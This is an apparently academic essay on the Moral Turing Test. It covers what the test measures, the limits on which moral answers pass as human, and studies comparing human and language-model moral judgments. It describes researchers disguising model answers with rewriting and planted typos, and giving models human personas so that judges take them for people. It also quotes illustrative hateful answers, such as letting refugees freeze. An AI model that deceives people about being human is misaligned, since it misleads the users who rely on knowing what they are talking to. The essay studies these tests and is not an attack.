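A test for moral agency should pass a hateful agent and fail a well-behaved machine that is not an agent. A test for good behavior should do the reverse, so no single pass rule can serve both purposes. The machines of most practical interest may be well behaved without being agents. Semler argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents in either sense, because they lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence, which is the ability to reach moral judgments by responding to the considerations that matter. If that is right, a test for agency should fail a chatbot whether its answers are kind or hateful, because it is not an agent.

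### Which purpose did the test's authors have?

Allen, Varner and Zinser treated passing the first version of the test as a mark of moral agency. The possibility that a machine might pass while defending extermination does not undermine this use of the test, because a human who defends extermination is also a moral agent.

The comparative version of the test in the 2000 paper serves a different purpose. If judges rate a machine as less moral than a human, it may still be a moral agent, just as a burglar is still a moral agent though he is less moral than his victim. Ranking the machine against a human makes sense only if the aim is to find out how well the machine behaves, so the paper changed purpose between its first design and its last.

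Allen stated the practical purpose more openly six years later. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. They disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could even have a mind. They described the engineering task as getting machines to act "as if they were moral agents", and wanted people to be confident that the machines' behavior "satisfies appropriate norms". They hoped for machines that would uphold shared ethical standards, protect civil rights and promote the welfare of others. They introduced the Moral Turing Test as a way of evaluating a machine's "moral aptitude" and repeated the worry that resemblance to humans might be too low a standard. A test that passes an advocate of extermination does not meet these aims.

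Later writers have taken up both purposes. *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics* treats the test as an attempted litmus test for moral agency. Thomas and Hussain treat it as a check on whether a system is moral or immoral. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020) uses it as a target for engineers who want to build human norms and values into machines. This is closer to a test of conduct, but repugnant views raise the question of which human norms the engineers should choose. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, discusses it alongside an Ethical Competence Test and a Machine Ethics Safety Test, and emphasizes the practical need for criteria for verifying AI systems ethically.

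Other descriptions of the test fit either purpose. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* presents it as a way to judge the success of an automated moral agent, which could mean success at being an agent or at being moral. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends it as sufficient to show that an AI acts morally, but "morally" has the same two opposites as "moral". The confusion extends well beyond this test. In a 2023 survey cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karina Vida and two colleagues examined nearly 100 papers on moral issues in AI and language processing and found it unclear whether the researchers were only describing people's moral views or also endorsing some of them.

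## What limits the range of answers that pass as human?

A machine cannot pass the conversation version of the test with just any answer. If it declared that people must return lost wallets only when the wallets are blue, most judges would probably take it for a machine. Which answers pass as human depends on what people actually believe, what judges expect them to believe, whether a judge can see the point of an answer, and how well a respondent's answers fit together under further questions. Some of these limits are much tighter than others, and a limit that excludes strange answers may still allow hateful ones.

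### What people actually believe

If some moral judgments are the same everywhere, a machine that contradicts them should stand out whichever reference population the experimenter uses. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from 603 anthropological sources on 60 societies around the world and coded whether each paragraph presented any of these behaviors as good or bad.

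The 761 paragraphs that contained a relevant moral judgment gave 962 observations, because some contained more than one. In 961 of these, the behavior was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

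The result rules out less than it seems to. The average society had evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviors, so some of the agreement may reflect gaps in the record. More importantly, Curry and colleagues counted going to war to defend one's group and seeking revenge for an injury as forms of cooperation. Their codebook describes respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". An earlier survey that they cite found that people considered vengeance by a victim's relatives legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38 of them. A machine would therefore contradict nearly everyone if it said it was wrong to help one's own brother, but not if it called for revenge on a neighboring people. Advocates of extermination usually claim to be defending their own group, so this shared core of morality does not exclude them either.

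People disagree more when they have to choose between lives. For *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and the player chose between two outcomes. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' ages and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

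Players did not always follow even these strong preferences. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than of sparing old ones. Since players had to save one side or the other, the young survived in about three-quarters of these decisions and the old in about one-quarter. A machine that chose the old would be in the minority, but its choice would still be a human one. Some of the majority's preferences were also harsh. Players tended to save executives over homeless people, and they were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

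Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, so choosing to save the old instead would be less unusual there. The players were volunteers who had found the game online, so the percentages don't describe the world's population.

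Surveys show that large minorities accept some practices that most people condemn. According to *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023), a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), more than a quarter of the world's people believe that a man can be justified in beating his wife. The data cover 80 countries and territories with 85% of the world's population. Respondents rated wife-beating from 1 ("never" justifiable) to 10 ("always"), and UNDP counted everyone who chose 2 or higher, so the figure includes people who think it almost never justifiable. Fewer would defend it outright.

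Suppose nevertheless that 25% of a reference population would say that a man may sometimes beat his wife. If a machine always gave that answer, the best judge would identify it 87.5% of the time, by the accuracy formula given earlier. When a judge asks only whether a person could say this, people's actual beliefs only loosely limit which answers pass. With other judges, those beliefs are a tight limit only when a view is rare and the judges know it is rare.

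### What judges expect people to believe

Judges rarely have survey data, so they have to guess how common a view is. Americans overestimate how many of their political opponents accept obvious wrongs. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues asked about 700 Democrats and Republicans what percentage of each party would approve of such wrongs, including child pornography. The average guess was 23% for the opposing party and 13% for the participant's own. In an article for Scientific American, the researchers put the true figure below 5% for both parties.

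Some participants may have exaggerated to insult the other side. To check this, Puryear and colleagues offered half of the participants a 50-cent bonus for guessing within five percentage points of the truth. Estimates for opponents were about three points lower with the bonus, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the exaggeration therefore appears to be sincere, although 50 cents is a small incentive.

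This error can change a judge's verdict. Suppose a respondent is equally likely to be a person or a machine, and the judge believes that 10% of machines would endorse an obvious wrong. The respondent then endorses it. If the judge knew that only 5% of people would do so, the judge would conclude that the respondent is twice as likely to be a machine as a person. A judge who thinks 23% of people would do so will conclude that the respondent is more than twice as likely to be a person. The error matters less when the judge compares two respondents and picks the one whose answer is more common among people, because even this judge expects most people to condemn the wrong.

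Part of the explanation may be what people read online. For *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 Americans, who guessed on average that about four in ten Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment. The true figure was 3.1%, counting only comments that software predicted nine in ten readers would find hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. It was 33% when the threshold was lowered to half of readers, so the size of the error depends heavily on what counts as toxic.

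In one of the studies, 185 participants accurately sorted sample comments into toxic and nontoxic, yet all except eight overestimated how many people wrote toxic comments. Misunderstanding the definition therefore did not explain the error. Lee and colleagues point out that the 3% of accounts that had posted toxic comments produced a third of all content on the site. Readers probably assumed that many people had written what came from a few prolific accounts. A judge with the same experience of the internet would find hateful writing familiar, even though few people produce it.

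Judges can also expect too little variety. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that each side underestimates how far the other shares its values, and that people exaggerate even the typical views of their own side. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes research in which liberals and conservatives each presumed that a typical opponent would care less about moral norms, although the two groups' own answers to moral dilemmas did not reliably differ on this point. A liberal judge who knows that a respondent is conservative might therefore find a compassionate answer out of character and suspect a machine. Similarly, a judge who had never heard of the Chuuk might not believe that a person would praise open theft.

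The participants in these studies were not trying to tell people from machines, so applying the results to the Moral Turing Test is an inference. The results suggest that judges who rely on their expectations of what people believe can reject decent people and accept a hateful machine. Mistaken expectations about obvious wrongs make hateful answers easier to accept as human, at least among Americans judging their opponents.

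### Whether the judge can see the point

Whether an answer passes as human cannot depend only on how common the view is, because judges regularly meet opinions they have never heard before. They can also ask themselves why anyone would hold such an opinion.

Suppose a local family and a refugee family both want the only empty house in town, and a judge asks who should get it. An ordinary answer would be: "Whoever needs it more. If the refugees are sleeping in a car with two kids, it's theirs." A hateful but familiar answer would be: "The locals, obviously. Those people bring crime and take what we built. Let them freeze." A third answer would be: "The family with the shorter surname. Giving it to the other one would be wrong."

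The third answer is no worse than tossing a coin, since one of the families has to go without. But a judge who accepted the second answer as human might well reject the third. Resentment and fear of outsiders are familiar, so the judge can follow the hateful respondent's thinking while being disgusted by it. The third answer has the same defect as Foot's duty to clasp one's hands, because nothing explains why the length of a surname should matter.

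The respondent can repair this by adding, "They need it equally, and nobody can rig a surname." The rule now looks like an eccentric way of drawing lots, which a person could easily have thought of. Praise for open theft likewise makes more sense once the judge learns that the respondent is praising fearlessness. Intelligibility therefore tightly limits unexplained answers, but a machine can often get around this limit by giving a plausible reason.

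A repugnant view passes as human more easily when the respondent expresses the hatred behind it. If the hateful respondent had instead written, "The refugees should freeze. I have nothing against them, and it wouldn't help anyone," the recommendation would be just as cruel, but it would also seem alien. The judge could no longer attribute it to anger or fear, and might start to wonder whether a machine had malfunctioned.

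People readily attribute hatred to one another. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* summarizes research in which Democrats and Republicans wrongly assumed that love motivates their own side and hatred motivates the other. A judge who already believes that hatred motivates the other party has little reason to think that a hateful answer must come from a machine.

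Language models seem to match people less well in attributing bad motives than in making moral verdicts. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models and two groups of 125 and 742 people a story about a physician who knows of fraudulent billing. In different versions, the physician stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's moral character across versions as people did, but they portrayed the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

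*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing human motive ratings with those of Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, and four Claude models. A judge would learn little by asking only whether the physician acted well. Asking why the physician did it might work better, because people would suspect a grudge or a wish for attention more often than the models would. These differences are between average ratings, so a single charitable answer would not prove that a respondent was a machine. But if judges learned to associate machines with thinking well of everyone, spite would make a respondent seem more human.

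### Whether the answers fit together

A judge who can keep asking questions can also test whether a respondent understands an answer by changing one detail of the case and seeing whether the respondent's verdict changes with it.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tried this with 30 short descriptions of behavior. These came from a set of 464 for which earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets rose and fell together perfectly.) They then changed a few letters or words in each description so that it looked similar but meant something different. For example, they changed a man cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" to a man cutting it off "to shave him".

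Each of 374 American participants was randomly assigned to rate either the original or the reworded items, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets. One, Centaur, was a version of Llama trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

| Respondent | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating after rewording |
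|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On the original items, the models' ratings were almost indistinguishable from the human averages. After the rewording, people's average rating for cutting off the beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81.

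A judge could not safely identify a machine from one such answer, because a person might misread "shave" as "shame", and people disagreed a good deal about many of the reworded items. But a respondent who made this kind of mistake repeatedly would look suspicious, even if its answers to the standard questions were perfect.

All four models were old by the standards of late 2026, and other researchers have had more success. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) discusses the rewording study alongside work by Lutz and colleagues, who found that some models could approximate the spread of human answers when given a carefully designed prompt with the right demographic details. Small changes in the prompt's format could still alter the results dramatically.

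Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that nearly all of 22 models respond when a morally relevant detail changes. They started with dilemmas in which the respondent can break a moral rule for a good purpose, and added one of three things: an explicit statement of the benefits, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship to the person affected. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Judges therefore can't count on a machine to ignore altered details.

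People and most of the models responded most strongly to different details. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, a close relationship increased rule-breaking by about 12 points, vivid suffering by 10 or 11, and stated benefits by 8. Most of the models responded most strongly to the benefits, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions. A model's agreement with people on the unaltered dilemmas also poorly predicted whether its answers would change as theirs did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of these dilemmas and a small model called OpenHermes on only 35%, but OpenHermes's answers changed more like people's when the new detail concerned benefits or suffering. Sauter and Schirmer's human sample was small, and detecting differences of a few percentage points would take many questions.

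A respondent can also be too consistent to pass as human. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including whether to steal food and whether to break a promise. They classified more than 600 answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. People at the lowest two stages think about punishment and self-interest, those at the middle two about social expectations and rules, and those at the highest two about abstract principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of people's. Stage four accounted for about half of human answers but only 10% of the models'.

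The models' type of reasoning hardly changed with the problem. The average stage was 5.28 for the stolen food and 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which a person can save several lives by sacrificing one. Kasat and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation above 0.90, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores across dilemmas. The version they describe is unaffected by any shift that all the models share, so the averages are clearer evidence. People tend to reason at different stages about different problems, so a judge might grow suspicious of a respondent who discusses a broken promise in the same elevated terms as a death in a lifeboat.

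"Near-identical" applies only to the level of the reasoning, so two answers can both appeal to principles and recommend opposite actions. Kasat and colleagues used other language models to score the answers and did not check the scores against human raters. They also never told the models being tested to answer like an ordinary person, which a machine taking the Moral Turing Test would presumably try to do. One of their three prompts asked for a moral philosopher's answer, which could be expected to discuss principles.

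Some of the models were also inconsistent in that they justified their choices with high principles, while the choices themselves better fit reasoning at stage three or four. People do this too, so it would be an uncertain sign of a machine. Coherence could tightly limit which answers pass as human in a long conversation with a skilled judge, but it hardly limits them on a fixed set of familiar questions.

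### Strange answers and hateful answers

Further questions affect the three respondents in the housing example differently. Suppose the judge asks who should receive the only available kidney. The ordinary respondent says it should go to the sickest patient, but admits they would want it for their daughter if she were on the list. The hateful one says "one of ours". When the judge points out that the surgeon is a refugee, he replies, "He's different. He works." The third respondent gives the kidney to the patient with the shortest surname.

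Only the third respondent is perfectly consistent, which makes the answers stranger, because the excuse about drawing lots no longer works when one patient is sicker than the other. The hateful respondent contradicts himself in a way the judge has probably heard before. If he had refused to make an exception for the surgeon, he would have resembled Hare's fanatic, who is also human. He also doesn't sound like the models Kasat and colleagues tested, because he talks about his own group rather than universal principles.

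Three of the four limits count against alien answers, because hardly anyone believes them, judges don't expect them, and judges can't see their point. The fourth, coherence, excludes them only if the machine contradicts itself. None of the four excludes an answer for being hateful, but a hateful answer can still reveal the machine if few comparators share the view and the judge knows this.

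## What happened when judges compared human and machine moral answers?

Nobody seems to have run the Moral Turing Test systematically for more than twenty years after it was proposed. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared answers from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, with answers from university students. Other researchers have compared language models with members of the public, newspaper columnists and professional philosophers. Judges could often recognize a machine, but they seem to have done so mostly by how it wrote. The experiments provide much less evidence about hateful answers, because the judges must have read very few of them.

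### Students against GPT-4

The judges compared ten pairs of short passages. In each pair, one passage by a student and one by GPT-4 explained why an action was or was not wrong. Five of the actions were moral offenses, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and the other five were breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

The judges were American adults, and the sample resembled the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The abstract counts all 299 who completed the survey, but Aharoni and colleagues dropped 13 who had failed simple checks of attention or comprehension and analyzed the other 286.

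Each judge read the pairs twice. In the first round, the judges did not know that a machine had written any of the passages. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which respondent was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could state no preference. When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the passages, only seven judges guessed that a machine had. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and in the second round the judges tried to pick it out.

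In the first round, judges found GPT-4's passages more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair than the students', and agreed with them more often. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4's lead was consistent but modest. Out of ten pairs, the median judge favored GPT-4 in one more pair than they favored the students on virtue, and in three more on intelligence.

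In the second round, judges identified GPT-4 in about 71% of judgments overall, ranging from 58% for a scenario about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a store. After a correction for running ten statistical tests, the result for the fire scenario was no longer clearly better than chance, but the other nine results were. GPT-4 therefore failed the version of the test based on identification.

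Aharoni and colleagues conclude that the machine passed the comparative version, with the same passages and judges. This supports the worry that led Allen, Varner and Zinser to propose that version, since judges recognized the machine even though they had not ranked it below the humans it was compared with. However, the judges compared what two respondents wrote about other people's actions, not what the respondents had done themselves.

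### Choosing the students' answers

Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course wrote the human passages, but the judges saw only one student's answer to each scenario. Two trained raters first checked that each answer was at least 150 characters long, addressed the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also rated its overall quality and how far they agreed with it. The highest-ranking answers went into the experiment.

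Scoring answers partly by agreement makes judges less likely to see unpopular views. Suppose 2% of students would give a repugnant answer to each scenario. The chance that at least one of 68 students does so on a given scenario is about 75%. If the experimenter then drew one answer at random for each of the ten scenarios, judges would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one repugnant answer. Ranking the answers partly by agreement brings that chance close to zero, unless the raters share the view. A careful, well-argued defense of the robber could have scored well on every criterion except agreement.

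The researchers screened the human answers because they had predicted that judges would do no better than chance, and wanted to test this prediction against strong answers. This makes sense for a comparison of quality, and it makes GPT-4's higher ratings more impressive. But it also changes the reference population from students in general to students whose answers two raters liked.

The researchers used GPT-4's first reply to each scenario without putting it through the same process. They reasoned that GPT-4's training on a huge body of human writing was already an extensive form of selection. Both sets of answers had passed through some filter before a judge saw them, but only the filter for human answers included a score for agreement.

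Even without screening, these ten scenarios would have produced few hateful answers. None was about an ethnic minority or a religious group. Hardly anyone defends armed robbery, and a student who accepts T-shirts at funerals is showing only a relaxed attitude to dress. The most likely exception is the scenario about a man who wears a skirt to the office, which might have drawn contempt from some students.

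### What gave GPT-4 away

One pair of answers concerns a man who robs a passerby for drug money. The student writes that he robbed "a hard-working person", a detail not in the scenario, "just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 refers to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemn the robbery, so their wording could help a judge tell them apart but their verdicts could not.

When judges picked differences from a list, 70% selected word choice and 70% selected length, both features of style. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief. Judges also selected differences more closely connected with content, including emotion (58%) and rationality (48%). In their own comments, 68% of judges described a machine passage as more rational or less emotional at least once. Aharoni and colleagues warn that the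 judges gave all these explanations after learning that a machine had written some of the passages, and that people don't always know how they reached a decision.

The researchers also suggest that judges may have recognized GPT-4 because its answers were better than the students', which would make it a real case of a machine too decent to pass. Their figures offer little support for this. Judges preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for the moral offenses than for the breaches of convention, so if better answers made the machine easier to recognize, judges should have identified it more often on the moral offenses. They did so slightly less often, at about 70% compared with 73%. Ten scenarios are too few to settle the matter, but writing habits that appear in every passage would explain the pattern better.

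Style may even explain the higher ratings. This is the thesis of a published reply to the experiment, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). If it is right, judges were responding to prose in both rounds, first as a sign of quality and then as a sign of a machine. (Whether higher ratings are evidence of better morality is a separate problem for the comparative version.)

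Turing's game assumes that the machine is trying to pass as human, but Aharoni and colleagues did not tell GPT-4 to sound human. They wanted to study the answers that ordinary users receive. At one point they say this choice made the judges' task harder, but they later acknowledge that judges might fail more often against a model told to imitate a person, which seems more plausible.

### One answer at a time

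Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, came closer to this by disguising some of the machine's answers. They used 60 scenarios from earlier moral psychology research. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were dilemmas in which the respondent could save several people by sacrificing one, either from a distance or with their own hands.

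Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a short justification. Two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, each answered every scenario 30 times. A new group of 230 judges then read about 45 answers each, one at a time instead of in pairs. About half the answers came from a machine. For each answer, the judges said whether a person or an AI had written it, and whether they agreed with the decision and the justification. They earned a small bonus for every correct identification.

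To disguise davinci-002's answers, the researchers had another model rewrite them. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, stay under 120 characters and make an occasional spelling mistake, and gave it three real human answers as examples. It made so many mistakes that the researchers had to correct about a fifth of them.

| Machine's answers | Correct identifications | Better than chance? | Above the 70% in Turing's forecast? |
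|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, beside a student's answer | About 71% | Yes | Yes |
| davinci-002, shown singly | 64% | Yes | No |
| davinci-003, shown singly | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| davinci-002 after rewriting, shown singly | Below 60% | Yes | No |

All four sets of answers fail under the rule that Allen, Varner and Zinser chose, but two pass under the 70% mark. Judges recognized the newer of the two GPT-3.5 models more easily, so a more capable model does not necessarily imitate people better.

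The rewriting lowered judges' accuracy while leaving the meaning of the answers mostly unchanged, which supports the idea that style matters. Before the rewriting, judges relied on length, typing errors and the use of "I". They also noticed formal expressions such as "additionally" and the word "appropriate", which the models kept repeating from the question. After the rewriting, human and machine answers contained similar numbers of typing errors, but judges still treated an error as a sign of a person.

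It is less clear whether the models' moral verdicts also helped judges identify them, and the researchers have changed their account. In a 2024 preprint of the study, they reported that the models were more inclined than people to endorse sacrificing one person to save several, and that judges seemed to notice. In the published version, they report that the models were no more utilitarian than people. Davinci-003 was less inclined than people to endorse such sacrifices when the respondent had to carry them out in person.

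The published version concludes that the judges reacted to vocabulary. They took words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of a machine, possibly because they expected machines to calculate costs and benefits. Davinci-003's verdicts may still have given the judges some help, since they recognized the model more easily in moral scenarios than in the others. Because Garcia and colleagues did not sort the answers by type of moral position, the effects of verdict and wording are hard to separate.

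In this experiment, the researchers removed only human answers that did not commit to a yes or a no. No rater screened the answers for agreement, so an unpopular view could reach the judges. Some scenarios also left room for monstrous answers. In one, people had to say whether it is appropriate to leave an injured man by the roadside to protect a car's leather seats. If any of the 30 people said it was, that answer stayed in.

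If 2% of people hold a view, the chance that at least one of 30 respondents expresses it is about 45%. Even then, a lone answer in favor of the leather seats would have told the researchers very little. The 77 judges read 46 answers each, which exactly accounts for the 3,542 answers in the set with davinci-002, so each answer apparently went to a single judge. One judge's guess isn't enough to estimate how judges react to callousness. The scenarios also test willingness to sacrifice people for some benefit, which is different from hating them.

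### Columnists and a professional ethicist

The result can depend on whose answers the machine's are compared with. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns. They showed each of 404 judges one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. The judges thought ChatGPT's advice was more balanced, complete and empathetic. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) summarize the study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* and report that the judges also could not tell which reply came from ChatGPT.

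Columnists write fluent, carefully edited prose, so their writing probably resembles a chatbot's more than undergraduates' writing does. Each judge in the columnist experiment also saw only one ChatGPT reply. Judges in the student experiment saw ten GPT-4 passages and read them all once before having to identify the machine, so they had a chance to notice patterns in its writing.

In the 2025 paper *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and three colleagues compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah teaches philosophy and law at New York University and answers readers' questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Scientific American reported that 900 judges rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended treating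 such findings with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

The advice covered 50 dilemmas, and judges saw no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In an earlier part of the research, judges also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to ordinary people's, although the differences were small. These ratings come from the comparative version of the test, so they do not measure how well GPT-4o could pass for Appiah.

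Meincke and colleagues note a weakness in the comparison with Appiah: some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have already seen his answers. Their own experiments used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example, so that judges would not simply reward a different way of writing.

Human and GPT-4 advice did about equally well when the style was roughly matched and the source was hidden. In a pilot study, judges chose GPT-4's advice as the more useful in 57% of cases. The judges included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, who chose GPT-4's advice slightly more than half the time, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. In the main experiment, with 642 people recruited online, those who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice in 53.7% of cases.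 They were judging which advice was more useful and were not trying to identify who wrote it.

In a few dilemmas, including one about moving other people's unattended beach gear, Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 answered more abstractly. This difference has more to do with content than style, and a judge trying to identify the machine might treat the noncommittal answers as a clue.

Using a professional as the human comparator also filters out repugnant views. Advice columnists keep their jobs only as long as editors and readers tolerate their advice, so they are unlikely to publish sincere defenses of extermination. When Appiah is the comparator, the reference population is one academic philosopher. Readers' questions could invite hateful answers, and one of the 20 was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. But Appiah and GPT-4 were both giving a reader practical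 advice, and neither had any reason to speak for people who would defend the Confederacy.

### Newer models

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models are now several generations old. Garcia and colleagues published in August 2026 but collected their data in early 2024. They describe their findings as a snapshot of one generation of models and call for new measurements of how often judges can detect current models.

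Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, looked more closely at the content of newer models' moral reasoning. They took dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should mention, and asked models to write their own checklists. On a sample of 100 cases, the checklists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included.

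Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, considerations that appeared only in a model's list also outnumbered those that appeared only in a philosopher's, by 2.26 to 1. For GPT-5.4 the ratio was more than four to one. Perhaps judges could learn to suspect a respondent who never overlooks anything, just as earlier judges suspected one who never made a typing error.

This is speculation, because an automated judge did the scoring and nobody had to guess who had written a checklist. The original scoring scheme for the dilemmas also includes a criterion for avoiding harmful advice, so a hateful answer would lose marks, which it would not in the first version of the Moral Turing Test.

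### When judges dislike an answer

None of these researchers set out to study repugnant views, but one finding suggests how judges might react to them. In the experiments by Garcia and colleagues, judges agreed less with answers they *believed* came from a machine, regardless of who or what wrote them. The gap appeared even in scenarios with no moral content. In the most personal dilemmas, the same judges agreed more with davinci-003's answers than with people's. Both results were possible because judges often mistook one source for the other.

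Garcia and colleagues think people favor their own group, humans, over machines. Meincke and colleagues have better evidence that a label can have this effect, because they randomly chose which judges would learn the source of the advice. Judges who knew which advice was GPT-4's chose it in 46.8% of cases, about seven percentage points less often than those who did not know. Both groups saw the same advice, so the label must have caused the difference.

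Disliking an answer may also lead a judge to conclude that no person would say it. Garcia and colleagues asked judges both whether they agreed with each answer and what they thought its source was, so their results cannot show which judgment influenced the other.

This second possibility matters more for the objection. If disagreement makes judges suspect a machine, they will tend to catch one that advocates extermination, because nearly all of them will disagree with it. But some of Jones and Bergen's participants took rudeness as a sign of a person, which would help a hateful machine pass. Which effect is stronger may depend on the answer's tone. Judges in both the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 experiments associated machines with cool, formal reasoning, so anger might help a hateful answer pass as human.

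### Adding a repugnant answer

One more pair of passages in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues could have tested whether judges can identify a hateful machine more often than they would by guessing. Each pair in that experiment received 286 judgments, and about 150 would give an 80% chance of showing this if judges' true success rate were 60%.

Suppose the experimenters had asked whether a town may drive out a minority, and had shown half of the judges a machine's answer in favor and the other half the same machine's answer against. Both groups would compare the machine's answer with an ordinary student's answer against expulsion. If judges identified the machine more often when its answer favored expulsion, they would be treating the hateful view as a sign of a machine. If they identified it less often, they would be treating the view as a sign of a person, and expressing it would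 help the machine pass. The two machine answers would have to match in length, vocabulary and tone, or style could again explain the difference.

To find out whether the machine can pass as one of the people who share its view, the experimenters would instead have to compare it with a student who sincerely favors expulsion. If 2% of students do, a class of 68 would contain one or two, and the raters would have to leave those students' answers in.

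Garcia and colleagues changed the style of the answers and kept their moral content roughly constant. To test the objection, experimenters have to change the moral content and keep the style roughly constant.

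## Have machines passed as human while voicing extreme views?

No controlled study appears to have tested repugnant moral answers in a Moral Turing Test. The nearest evidence comes from general Turing tests, surveys about propaganda and politics, and two occasions when people released bots into online forums without telling users.

### Playing a person

Jones and Bergen used the right procedure, but tested ordinary conversation instead of extreme views. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The study first appeared in 2025 and covers 1,023 games, played by psychology students in San Diego and people recruited online.

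All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, the instructions also gave them the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it had the persona and 36% when it did not. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the rates were 56% and 38%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

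A rate of 73% means the judges were right in only 27% of games, so they were not just guessing. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 still passes because a machine fails only when judges do better than chance. Jones and Bergen attribute the result to GPT-4.5 matching the judges' idea of a person better than many real people did.

Later tests gave similar results. In 15-minute games, judges mistook GPT-5, given the same persona, for the human 59% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has much less training data than English. They had the model write its own role instructions. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few judges, the true accuracy could easily be as high as two-thirds. Judges who relied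 on linguistic cues, above all colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

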